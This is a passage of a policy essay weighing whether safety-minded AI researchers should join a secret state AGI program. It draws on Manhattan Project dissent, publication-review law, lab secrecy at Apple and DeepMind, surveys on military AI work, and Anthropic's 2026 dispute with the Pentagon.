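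Secrecy could hide honest mistakes as well. When a company releases a model, outside researchers find faults that its own staff missed, but they could not test a classified one. An open program like the one Chessen and Martell propose in Lawfare would avoid much of this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff for a closed program, which would help but would be a poor substitute for thousands of independent critics.

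Joining could also speed up the race. 80,000 Hours advises against work whose main effect is to bring powerful AI sooner, but recommends some safety and security posts at the companies building it. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field.

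In its 2024 advice on working at AI companies, 80,000 Hours tells readers to be willing to leave if they come to think their work is harmful. A state program that restricted departures would make leaving much harder. 80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues can gradually change a recruit's mind about the risks, which seems more likely at a remote site where she could discuss her work only with them.

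### Would someone else take the job?

Some people answer the objections to joining with the replaceability argument, which is that the employer would otherwise hire someone else. A researcher's effect is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, so if an equally good candidate is available, her choice changes little.

80,000 Hours finds the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak. An employer usually makes an offer to the person it expects to do the job best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that frontier labs are short of talent, in which case each recruit adds to the work done. And someone who believes the work is harmful has a moral reason not to do it even if another person would. A state program would probably have fewer replacements to choose from than a lab,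 because candidates would need frontier experience, a security clearance and a willingness to take a pay cut.

Whether a safety-minded researcher raises or lowers risk by joining can depend on who would otherwise get the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one point is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of an AI catastrophe. Her technical work would add 10 points by bringing dangerous systems sooner, and her caution would remove 6 because she would notice problems and argue for delay. The next candidate would add 8 and remove 1. Her joining would therefore add 4 points if the job would otherwise stay empty, but remove 3 if the next candidate would otherwise take it.

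If the program is certain to hire the other candidate when she refuses, her joining adds 2 points of risk through extra capability (10 − 8) and removes 5 through extra caution (6 − 1). The risk falls by 3 points. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she adds 10 points and removes 6, so the risk rises by 4. If p is the probability that the program would fill the post without her, joining changes the risk by

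(10 − 8p) − (6 − p) = 4 − 7p

She makes the program safer only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

The calculation so far assumes managers act on all the cautious advice they get. If they act on only a fraction q of it, whoever gives it, the change in risk is (10 − 8p) − q(6 − p). The table shows this change in points, and negative numbers mean less risk.

| Chance that someone else would fill the post | Managers act on all cautious advice | Managers act on half | Managers act on none |
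|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 50% | +0.5 | +3.25 | +6 |
| 0% | +4 | +7 | +10 |

Even if someone else is certain to take the job otherwise, a safety-minded researcher who joins makes the program safer only if managers act on more than 40 percent of the researcher's advice.

Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If a faster American program made the world safer by lengthening its lead over China, the recruit's technical skill would be a reason to join. If she could remove 4 points of risk by working at an independent safety organisation, she should do that instead, since joining removes 3 at best.

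Being hard to replace gives a researcher more reason to accept a post in pure safety research, but less reason to accept one that mainly makes models more capable. A safety researcher who adds 1 point of risk and removes 6 makes the program 5 points safer if her post would otherwise have stayed empty, but hardly any safer if a similar person would have taken it.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

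It is hard to guess how much cautious advice a secret program would act on, but the Manhattan Project offers one test. In June 1945 James Franck, a refugee physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It expected that without an agreement, other countries would catch up within about ten years.

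Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising it. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) found that an adviser told Stimson about the report on 26 June but wrongly described it as opposing any use of the bomb at that time. Franck's committee had accepted that the United States might use the bomb after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. It is uncertain whether Stimson read the report.

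The government had largely made its decision before Franck's committee finished. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising on the bomb, had recommended using it without warning. A panel of four physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.

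Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He then held it until 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. An assistant to Stimson filed it, and Truman never saw it.

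Secrecy also limited how many people could sign the petition. Military authorities stopped it at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos. Many other workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not have an opinion on its use.

Compton also had a colleague, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists that July. About two thirds of those eligible voted, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

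| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
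| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* describes how someone used these figures to claim that 87 percent favoured some military use, the total for the first three options. The same votes show that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a chance to surrender before full use. The most popular option was also ambiguous. Kirstein notes that "military demonstration" was often a euphemism for bombing a city, so scientists who chose it may have meant very different things.

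None of these efforts changed how the United States used the bomb. The physicists started only after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation, and they advised on wartime strategy, where officials had little reason to defer to them. Safety researchers in an AGI program could start earlier and would mostly advise on technical risks, which they understand better than their managers. But the Chicago scientists were not asking for much. Kirstein shows that neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition opposed using the bomb in all circumstances. Even those requests did not reach the president intact, so a recruit should not assume that hers would.

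The government also used respected scientists to make dissent easier to dismiss. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the government set up the panel of four physicists partly to appease worried colleagues and was free to ignore its advice. The Interim Committee's recording secretary later dismissed Szilard's petition partly because scientists already had the panel to represent them. A well-known safety researcher who joined an AGI program could similarly lend her reputation to decisions she had no power to change.

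It is unclear how much the signers suffered for their dissent. Groves looked for evidence against Szilard while the petition was circulating (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer as "important" or "not important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers kept working on weapons after the war; many could not get a clearance, and others did not want to continue.

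Szilard expected his petition to fail but wanted scientists' objections on record, according to *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers. Even putting objections on record proved difficult. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that when one of the scientists who wrote the Franck Report asked to publish it in 1946, censors removed several purely political passages, including a warning that other nations might come to see the United States as another Germany.

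Scientists had far more influence after the war, when they could speak in public. Garisto, writing for the American Physical Society, describes their campaign against the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. The bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control of atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The campaigners had authority because they had built the bomb. A researcher might therefore join an AGI program expecting to have most of her influence after she left, if she could then speak freely.

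### Dissent at a frontier lab

People who leave frontier labs can usually speak more freely than people who left the Manhattan Project. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI when he resigned, and Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he left Anthropic. According to Kirstein, officials threatened to arrest Joseph Rotblat if he discussed why he left Los Alamos.

Companies can also pressure people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. According to 80,000 Hours, it ended the practice after a public outcry. Outsiders could pressure OpenAI because they learned about the agreements, but a state could make a similar disclosure a crime.

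There is much less evidence that the resignations changed how OpenAI built its models, and the company disbanded the team Leike had led. 80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints and resignations often make no difference, and that people should not join a company largely in the hope of changing it from inside. This warning applies more strongly to a classified program, where dissenters would have trouble finding allies outside.

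### Conditions to ask for before joining

A recruit has the most bargaining power before she accepts the job, especially if she would be hard to replace. She could start by asking for a protected channel for dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one modelled on the channel at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. At the commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement, and the dissenter can appeal against its decision. At the AGI program, a surrogate could argue the case so that the dissenter stayed anonymous.

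This could work under classification, because panel members with clearances could read the evidence. Anonymity would be harder to protect. If only four people knew about a training run, their manager could probably guess which of them had complained.

Legal protection for dissenters is also uncertain. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, has called the protection for people who use existing dissent channels "untested". The law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be difficult to prove before an AI system has done any harm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

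The program could end a dissenting researcher's work by withdrawing her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies to use clearances to punish whistleblowers, but inspectors general, not courts, usually investigate complaints.

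A right to resign publicly would be harder to enforce. The program could promise to let a researcher announce that she had left, but she could not reveal classified reasons, and whistleblower law does not protect public disclosure of classified information. Prepublication review, which requires her to submit writing to the government before publishing it, could delay even an unclassified explanation. She could ask the program to approve a sentence in advance, such as "I resigned because I think the program is taking unacceptable risks", and to let her give the details to members of Congress in a closed session. If officials later blocked the agreed sentence, she could at least show those members that the program had broken its promise.

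She could also refuse to join unless an independent board had the power to stop the program. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts and require its supermajority approval for each major stage of training and use. The board's decisions would need to be binding. The existing board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities can make the Energy Department respond to its recommendations but not accept them. Officials could also weaken a board by delaying its members' security clearances or withholding classified information from them.

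Authority to halt work would depend least on courts or Congress. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could immediately stop a training run by going through one designated colleague. The person who stopped it would have to justify the decision within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line.

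Short pauses in training would delay the program only modestly, though managers might worry that spies would use them for sabotage. If each of 300 researchers stopped training for an hour once a year, the program would lose 12.5 days, or about 3 percent of the year. It would be harder to ensure that researchers could still stop a run once managers felt they were losing a race. A recruit could ask to watch a drill before accepting the job, to see whether the most junior person in the room could actually stop the run.

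## How strongly do secrecy and publication bans deter researchers?

A state AGI program's secrecy would affect its researchers every day, even those who never had reason to dissent. US agencies classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its release could harm national security. They can also label material connected with intelligence sources and methods as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Compartmentalisation further limits what people with a clearance may read.

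A researcher working under this kind of secrecy loses public credit, since other scientists can't cite work they haven't seen and a future employer can't judge it. She also learns less from colleagues, who may not tell her about results outside her task. Nobody outside the program can repeat her experiments, so her mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. Security rules may also require her to move to a remote site, leave her phone at the door and get approval before she travels abroad.

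Researchers will differ in which drawbacks they mind most. A new PhD needs papers to build a reputation, while a famous scientist can do without them for a few years. A safety-minded researcher may care most about outside checks, and a parent about moving. Some of the drawbacks may also be temporary. Within a week of the attack on Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the bomb project that named many of its leading scientists. But an AGI program might publish nothing similar for decades, particularly if the armed forces were still using its models.

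### The duty to submit writing for review

People sign Standard Form 4414 before they get access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The form obliges them to submit any writing, including fiction, for prepublication review if it contains SCI or they have reason to believe it derives from SCI. Aschenbrenner's core team would work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling SCI, so its members would probably all sign this form.

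The researcher sends a draft to the agency that granted them access to classified information. Reviewers check it for classified material and, at the Defense Department, for export-controlled and other protected information. They can also send it to any other agency with an interest in it. The agency then either clears the draft or identifies passages to remove. The researcher can appeal within the agency and then go to court. The duty to submit drafts has no end date and continues after the researcher leaves the program.

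The Supreme Court upheld the duty to submit writing for review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. It asked the court to make Snepp submit his future writing and hand over all his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

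The trial court granted both requests. An appeals court upheld the order but let Snepp keep the profits, because it thought he had a right to publish unclassified material. The Supreme Court sided with the government on both points, and three justices dissented. The majority reasoned that a former agent might reveal something harmful without realising it, so the agency should review the material first. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that no law authorised the government to take the profits of a book that contained no secrets. Losing royalties would matter little to an AI researcher, since scientific papers earn none, but breaking a court order can lead to fines or jail.

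Five former employees challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), suing the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They argued that the rules were too broad and vague, and that reviewers had too much power to cut and delay. If they had won, the four agencies would have had to stop enforcing their review rules. Four of the five had submitted books, and the table shows how long they waited.

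| Author | Agency | Agency's target | Longest wait described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar | ODNI | 30 days | 3 months |
| Richard Immerman | ODNI | 30 days | 6 months |
| Mark Fallon | Defense Department | 30 working days | 7 months |
| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 30 days, longer for complex work | 11 months |

Immerman won back on appeal about 80 percent of the text that reviewers had cut from his history of the CIA. According to the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for the plaintiffs, he had used only declassified and other public sources. The CIA also made Goodman remove a discussion of armed drones that he had based on public reports. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and the courts dismissed the case without testing them.

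The appeals court accepted that the rules had plausibly discouraged the plaintiffs from writing, which gave them the right to sue, but it ruled for the government. Judge Paul Niemeyer wrote that the plaintiffs had signed the agreements voluntarily and that review was a reasonable way to protect secrets. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page.

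These rules would be especially awkward for an AI researcher who went back to a frontier lab. A retired spy can write about other subjects, but the researcher would still be working on how to train and control models. She might find it hard to tell which of her new ideas came from classified work, so she would have to submit a great deal for review or write less. AI moves so fast that someone else may well publish the same result while she waits.

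### Secrecy at Los Alamos

A program's designers have some choice over how much researchers may tell each other. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. He thought this also made the project more efficient, because scientists stuck to their own tasks instead of satisfying their curiosity.

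Robert Oppenheimer wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to talk freely with each other, because nobody could know in advance which result in chemistry or explosives would help solve a problem in physics. Groves accepted this in return for strict controls at the fence. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff from every division could hear about the laboratory's progress and problems.

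Groves later said the colloquium was useful mainly for morale and was a major security hazard. Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Groves thought the colloquium had made Fuchs's spying more damaging. But Fuchs worked on the plutonium bomb himself, so he would have known a lot about it even under stricter rules.

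Critics of compartmentalisation thought it slowed research. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people who each knew part of an answer could not put the parts together. His estimate was a guess, and he disliked Groves. Richard Feynman, who supervised young soldiers doing calculations at Los Alamos, recalled that they solved three problems in the nine months before Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the work was for, and nine in the next three months. The soldiers had also gained practice and found better methods, so knowing the purpose probably explains only part of their ninefold increase in speed.

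Even the relatively open rules at Los Alamos helped drive out one senior physicist. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, writing that he found the concern with security "morbidly depressing", especially the talk of censoring letters and telephone calls. He had also quarrelled with Groves, and nearly all his colleagues stayed. However, they were working to win a war and, unlike some AI researchers today, had no offers worth millions of dollars from frontier labs.

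In an AGI program with 300 researchers, 44,850 pairs of people could exchange ideas (300 × 299 / 2). Splitting the researchers into ten sealed groups of 30 leaves only 4,350 pairs, about 10 percent. In return, a single spy learns the work of one group instead of all ten. But if five spies end up in groups at random, they expose on average 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, of the work. Compartmentalisation therefore protects less as the number of spies grows, while still preventing about 90 percent of pairs from exchanging ideas.

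### Phones, travel and remote sites

A program could also limit its strictest rules on private life to a few people. Researchers at RAND, led by Sella Nevo, have defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest should withstand the most capable state spies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the kind of building that level might require, with thick concrete walls, computers cut off from outside networks and zones where phones and fitness trackers are banned. Staff would also face continuous monitoring, which the National Security Agency expanded after Edward Snowden leaked its documents.

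Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up instead if someone told them to live in rural North Dakota. Nevo thinks most would not have to accept such conditions. Much of the work at a lab doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so only small groups would need to work under the highest level of protection. He admits that most people would dislike being in one of those groups.

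Nevo's answer works better for weights than for algorithms. A program can lock weights in a guarded data centre, but researchers remember algorithms and can pass on a good idea in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner wants to protect both. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms explain most of the recent progress in AI, the program would have to closely monitor the people who know them, who are also the recruits it would most need.

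### Apple and Google DeepMind

Apple is a rare example of an employer that relaxed its secrecy to recruit. In 2015 its AI researchers attended conferences without presenting papers and named their employer only if asked directly, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015). New recruits could not announce their jobs on LinkedIn or Twitter. Yoshua Bengio said that the strongest researchers avoided places like this, and that they chose employers by their future colleagues, their freedom and whether they could stay part of the scientific community.

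Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* reports that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI, also thought secrecy could hurt Apple's hiring. LeCun was competing for the same people and offered them open research, so he had an incentive to say this.

In December 2016 Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced that the company's researchers could publish. The aim was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016). The first paper, on using artificial images to teach computers to recognise images, came out the same month. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, notes that Apple did not explain how it would decide what to keep secret.

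Apple evidently thought its publication ban was driving away good recruits, even though it could afford to pay almost anything. None of these reports measures how many people Apple lost or whether hiring improved afterwards. The case also dates from 2016, when a researcher who disliked Apple's rules could publish at Google or Facebook for similar pay. Fewer of the best-paying employers are that open now.

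Google DeepMind has since become less open. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had toughened internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing.

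Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, had left DeepMind the month before. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explains that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He considered starting a nonprofit or applying to be a professor, but joined Anthropic for a year. He understood that Anthropic published its safety research but kept its training methods secret, and this policy suited him. He admits that he received assurances other recruits might not get.

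Carlini's departure is one of the clearest cases of a researcher leaving a frontier lab because of its publication rules. It also suggests that how strongly a ban deters researchers depends on the subject of the banned papers. He seems to have had no objection to secrecy about training, but he would not accept it for research on security flaws, which he thinks everyone needs to know about.

It is harder to tell how many others left DeepMind for this reason. Nolan reports, from Zeki's data, that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggest that the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But pay and morale could also explain the fall, and many who left joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep important details of how they train their models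 secret.

### Would a state ban cost lab staff much more?

A government could argue that frontier labs already publish so little that their staff would hardly notice a ban. When OpenAI began in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept model weights and training procedures secret, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 46 out of 100 and OpenAI 35 for what they disclose about their models. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest models.

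These sources cover what companies reveal about their products, and an individual researcher may have more freedom to publish than they suggest. The government's argument is fairly convincing for a training-methods researcher, since she already gave up publishing her best results when she joined the lab. It is much weaker for a safety or security researcher whose employer lets her publish most of her work.

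Even researchers who work on training get some public credit at a company. They can sometimes publish a less sensitive paper, or a sensitive one after a delay, and give talks about it. They can also tell people where they work and point to a model that millions use. A classified program could prohibit all of this, even naming their employer.

Stern's estimate that biologists accept about 25 percent less pay in order to publish gives a rough idea of what the remaining freedom is worth. Suppose a lab's selective papers and talks preserve half the value of full freedom to publish for a researcher who earns $3 million a year. If the value of money rises with its logarithm, a complete ban would be as bad for her as a pay cut of

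1 − 0.75^0.5 ≈ 13 percent

or about $400,000 a year. If the lab's rules preserve only a tenth of the value, the ban is equivalent to a cut of about 3 percent, or $85,000. Both figures are small next to a 90 percent pay cut, so a publication ban alone would probably not decide the matter for most frontier researchers. Sealed groups, monitoring and a remote site would come on top of it, and frontier-lab staff would find most of those conditions new.

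The difference could shrink if labs became more secretive. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what labs would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, half expected labs to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public release. But more secrecy might also lead some researchers to look for work they can publish. The Information (2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, a billionaire co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, is urging academics to publish openly instead of joining big technology companies.

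Researchers can also escape a company's secrecy more easily than a classified program's. People who leave a lab still have to protect its trade secrets, but Carlini recovered much of his freedom to publish by changing employers, and noted that he could leave Anthropic after two months if he disliked it. A researcher who left a classified program would still have to submit related work for review, whatever her new employer's rules on publishing.

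## Will AI researchers accept military command and military uses?

Researchers who accept secrecy may still object to working for the armed forces, either because they don't want to take orders from officers or because they don't want their work to help kill or spy on people. A government would have to answer these objections differently. Putting civilians in charge would satisfy researchers who object to military command, even if the army used the results. It wouldn't satisfy those who object to the uses, who might be happy to work under a general on a system that predicts floods.

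Military rank would also make it harder for researchers to refuse to work on a particular use. A civilian who thinks an order is wrong can usually resign, but an officer who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial.

### The plan to commission scientists at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project nearly made its physicists army officers. General Groves and James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the government's wartime research, planned Los Alamos as an army laboratory whose scientists would be commissioned. Oppenheimer agreed, and by early 1943 he had taken the first steps towards becoming a lieutenant colonel.

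Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected. Both were already doing research for the armed forces as civilians at a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so they were not refusing war work. They thought scientists needed the freedom to make technical decisions and to tell their superiors when they were wrong, which is hard under a system of military rank. Oppenheimer warned Conant in February that the project could lose the support of other physicists too.

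Later that month Conant and Groves put a compromise in writing. The University of California would run the laboratory under contract, and the scientists would remain civilians during the early experiments. They might become officers when the work reached its more dangerous final stage, but not before 1 January 1944. Bacher accepted on condition that his acceptance letter would also count as his resignation from the day the army took over. The takeover never happened, and Bacher went on to lead one of the main divisions that developed the plutonium bomb.

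Rabi stayed at MIT and visited Los Alamos as a consultant. He had also told Oppenheimer that he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be "the culmination of three centuries of physics". Civilian control was therefore enough to recruit Bacher, who objected mainly to military command, but not Rabi, who also had doubts about the bomb.

This is good evidence that a few hard-to-replace scientists can change the terms of command, even in wartime. Frontier AI researchers are just as scarce and have better-paid alternatives. However, they may not face the same demand, since none of the three proposals for a state AGI program would give researchers military rank. The government chain of command that Aschenbrenner describes could be largely civilian.

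Some people from the AI industry have accepted military rank. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a part-time reserve unit. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. They could keep their civilian careers, so their example is weak evidence of who would serve full-time under military command.

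### Surveys about military uses

Most of the evidence on military uses comes from three surveys that are at least five years old. None asked whether respondents would serve under military command.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, ran the survey that asked most directly about willingness to work on defence-funded AI. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), it emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies and got 160 responses (4 percent). Of the 140 people who gave their general feeling about working on an AI project with Defense Department money, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative.

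Each respondent also read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 18 were willing to work on it. Only 8 of 19 were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. With so few people in each group, the true share willing to work on the headsets could plausibly be from about 23 to 64 percent, but the gap between relief and combat is too large to explain by chance.

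Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers more like the people a state AGI program would want to recruit. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers from around the world who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. They asked whether respondents would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on a given military use. Opposition ranged from slight for logistics to very strong for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

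The largest sample comes from *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study by the research institute RAND. It surveyed software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and graduates of top computer science departments. RAND collected 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021, but CSET puts the response rate at only 1.1 percent. The Pentagon's AI centre and another Pentagon office paid for the study, according to RAND's report. RAND asked how comfortable people were with various uses of AI, which is a weaker test than asking whether they would work on them.

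| Survey | Use described | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it |
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather with US allies | 81% willing |
| Aiken and colleagues | Headsets for US soldiers in combat | 42% willing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed |
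| Zhang and colleagues | Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| RAND | Lethal force by AI without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable |

The percentages measure different things, but all three surveys found that most people in AI and software did not reject military work as such. Their answers depended heavily on what the armed forces would do with their work.

Suppose a government approaches 2,000 frontier researchers, and the CSET percentages correctly predict how many are willing to do the work. Suppose also that a fifth of those willing would accept the pay and pass the background checks. A program that researchers saw as humanitarian would then recruit 344 people (2,000 × 0.86 × 0.2), and one they saw as a way to win battles would recruit 168. Only the first would recruit enough people for a core team of 300.

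A researcher can tell a headset contract from a weather contract before she starts, but an AGI model that can do nearly all mental work could both forecast storms and pick targets. She would have to decide whether she trusted the people who controlled it. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to rate their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73 on average, while the American public gave it 1.56. Respondents in general trusted their government more than its military, which is a reason to put a program under a civilian department.

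Distrust of the military also varies by agency. Most respondents to the CSET survey had a favourable view of the Navy and of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research. On average, they rated the National Security Agency slightly unfavourably. A program run by an agency with a reputation for open-ended research might therefore put off fewer people than one run by a spy agency.

These surveys are weak evidence about frontier researchers in 2026. Most recipients did not reply, and strong views about the military may have made people either more or less likely to do so. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and most of the frontier labs' defence work. There seems to be no comparable survey from 2025 or 2026, so the best recent evidence is how lab staff have reacted to real defence contracts.

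### From Project Maven to Anthropic's red lines

The best-known protest before 2026 was at Google. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage and other images, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to support the use of AI in weapons. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, 59 percent supported the decision to withdraw and 9 percent opposed it.

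The protest did not stop the project. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone surveillance work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Microsoft had also kept its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2018 despite complaints from its staff. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. By then Anthropic was also working with the Pentagon, and its model Claude later ran in the Maven system that the defence software company Palantir built for the armed forces.

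Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about the limits on this work. Its chief executive wrote in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used them for tasks such as intelligence analysis. But the company would not let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use".

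The Pentagon said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or remove people from targeting decisions, but Fortune (2026) noted that the Pentagon and Anthropic might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's proposed compromise wording would let the Pentagon ignore the limits at will.

Talks failed at the end of February. President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, to stop adversaries from sabotaging American military systems. Within hours of the talks failing, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected.

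Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. The same day, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness.

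The courts have so far disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. She struck down one of the two labels and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

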